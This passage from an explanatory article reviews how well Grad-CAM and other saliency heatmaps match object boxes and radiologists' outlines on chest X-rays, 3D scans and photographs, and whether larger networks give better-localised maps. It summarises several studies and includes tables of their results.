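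Liang and colleagues then showed that training can greatly change the box score while the formula for the map stays the same. They used labelled boxes to train a small gate, which gives each position of the last grid a value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the features by these values before averaging. The training objective did not include the Grad-CAM maps, which were computed from the features before the gate. The box score rose from 58.4% to 71.5% on birds and from 75.7% to 83.2% on dogs, with almost no change in classification accuracy. The table compares versions of the bird network, with all values in percent.

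| Training | Box score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 58.4 | 74.9 |
| Gate trained on boxes, other layers below it frozen | 59.7 | – |
| Gate trained on boxes from the wrong images | 61.9 | – |
| Gate trained on boxes but not used for classification | 68.3 | about 74.5 |
| Gate trained on boxes and used for classification | 71.5 | 74.8 |
| Class activation map itself trained on boxes | 76.9 | 73.7 |

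The most informative comparison is between the network whose gate plays no part in classification and the network trained only on labels. Both have a pooled linear head, so before clipping their maps divide the class score exactly. The first still scores ten points higher, which can only be because training on boxes changed its features. The frozen network barely improved, which supports this explanation. Boxes from the wrong images helped a little, presumably because they still show where birds tend to be.

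When the network does use the gate, the map is no longer exact. If $g(i)$ is the gate's value at position $i$ and $M_c(i)$ is the usual sum of weighted features, the class score is

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g(i)\, M_c(i).$$

A position with $M_c(i) = 10$ and a gate of 0.1 contributes as much as one with $M_c(i) = 1$ and a gate of 1, but Grad-CAM before the gate shows the first as roughly ten times brighter. Liang and colleagues checked that the gate hardly affects the map by ignoring the gate's own gradient, which made the map equal to $M_c$ up to scale and clipping and changed the box score only from 71.5% to 71.2%. The network with the best box score among those that never trained on maps therefore has a less accurate map of what each position contributes than the ordinary classifier does.

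### Radiologists' outlines

Medical researchers often use heatmaps to check that a classifier uses the diseased area of an image, so several groups have compared maps with outlines drawn by doctors. Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight methods on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), using outlines of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and boxes around pneumonia. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of highlighted pixels inside the outline and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. They also scored networks trained directly on the outlines or boxes, and an average of all the training and validation outlines, which was the same for every patient.

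| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM's score was not significantly different from that of the average outline. For pneumonia, the average outline scored higher than every method except XRAI, which highlights whole regions instead of separate pixels. A doctor trying to locate the disease would have learned about as much from the average outline, which is the same for every patient. Grad-CAM maps from the trained networks scored higher than those from random networks, so the maps reflected something the networks had learned.

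Arun and colleagues also scrambled the weights of an Inception v3 and used SSIM to compare the maps from before and after. As a baseline, they used the similarity between maps of unrelated scans, which takes the smoothness of Grad-CAM maps into account. Grad-CAM maps changed enough to pass, but those from XRAI, the best method by overlap on both datasets, did not. Guided Backpropagation also passed, although it had failed on photographs. Arun and colleagues also tested whether two separately trained networks produce similar maps. Grad-CAM maps had an SSIM above 0.5 for pneumonia but not for pneumothorax. Low similarity does not necessarily mean the mapping method is flawed, since two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence.

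*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again to show how well experts agree. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best of the seven methods, but its average IoU with the first outlines was 26.6% lower than the second group's (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%). Its brightest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose.

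Individual findings differ widely from the averages. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists', but for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, it was 56.1% higher. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or occurred in several places at once. The networks recognised support devices such as tubes and wires very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet the average IoU for these devices was 0.163, and the brightest point hit the device in only 35.7% of cases. A coarse grid can't trace a thin tube, but this explains the low IoU better than it explains why the brightest point so often missed the device.

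Saporta and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the networks or the maps are at fault. The exact sum narrows the possibilities if their DenseNet-121 kept its usual pooled linear head, because a Grad-CAM map at the last layer then gives the right contributions apart from clipping. The remaining explanations are then that the networks used evidence outside the outlines, that receptive fields carried evidence to other positions, or that the grid was too coarse. Draelos and Carin cite an X-ray classifier that did use the wrong evidence, predicting pneumonia from metal tokens in the image. A correct map of that classifier would fail any comparison with outlines of the lungs.

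Three-dimensional scans have been harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a single radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional ResNet without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core. The maps were a baseline for the paper's own method.

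### Larger networks

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) found that larger networks did not consistently produce maps that matched object outlines better, although larger networks usually learn more abstract features. They tested 11 networks with five explanation methods on three datasets. The largest network did best by a statistically significant margin in only 11 of 90 comparisons between sizes of the same design. Smaller networks matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the differences were small.

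One of their measures is the share of the map's N brightest pixels that fall inside the outline, where N is the number of pixels the outline contains. A random map would score, on average, the fraction of the image that the outline covers, which is in the first row of the table. The other rows show some of the Grad-CAM results in percent.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Pets | COVID-19 X-rays | Pneumothorax X-rays |
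|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | – | 29.7 | 18.1 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 36.8 | 25.8 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 41.1 | 25.3 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 23.5 | 45.8 | 26.6 | 1.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 38.3 | 22.1 | 2.4 |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.1 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 1.7 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 85.5 | 31.3 | 19.5 | 0.9 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 302.8 | 31.5 | 20.3 | 1.6 |

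Larger networks sometimes scored better, as ResNet-101 did on pets and DenseNet-201 did on COVID-19 scans, but the two largest, both vision transformers, scored barely better than chance. These transformers lack the convolutional grid that Grad-CAM was designed for, so their scores may reflect the adapted method more than the networks' size.

On pneumothorax, every network in the table scored close to chance, although most classified the scans fairly well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.80 to 0.87. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have relied on something outside the outlines, such as imaging artefacts, but they note that the outlines were also very small. The average outline covered 709 pixels, while a single cell of a ResNet's last grid corresponds to 1,024 pixels at this image size. Even if the right cell were the brightest, many of the highlighted pixels would fall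 outside the outline.
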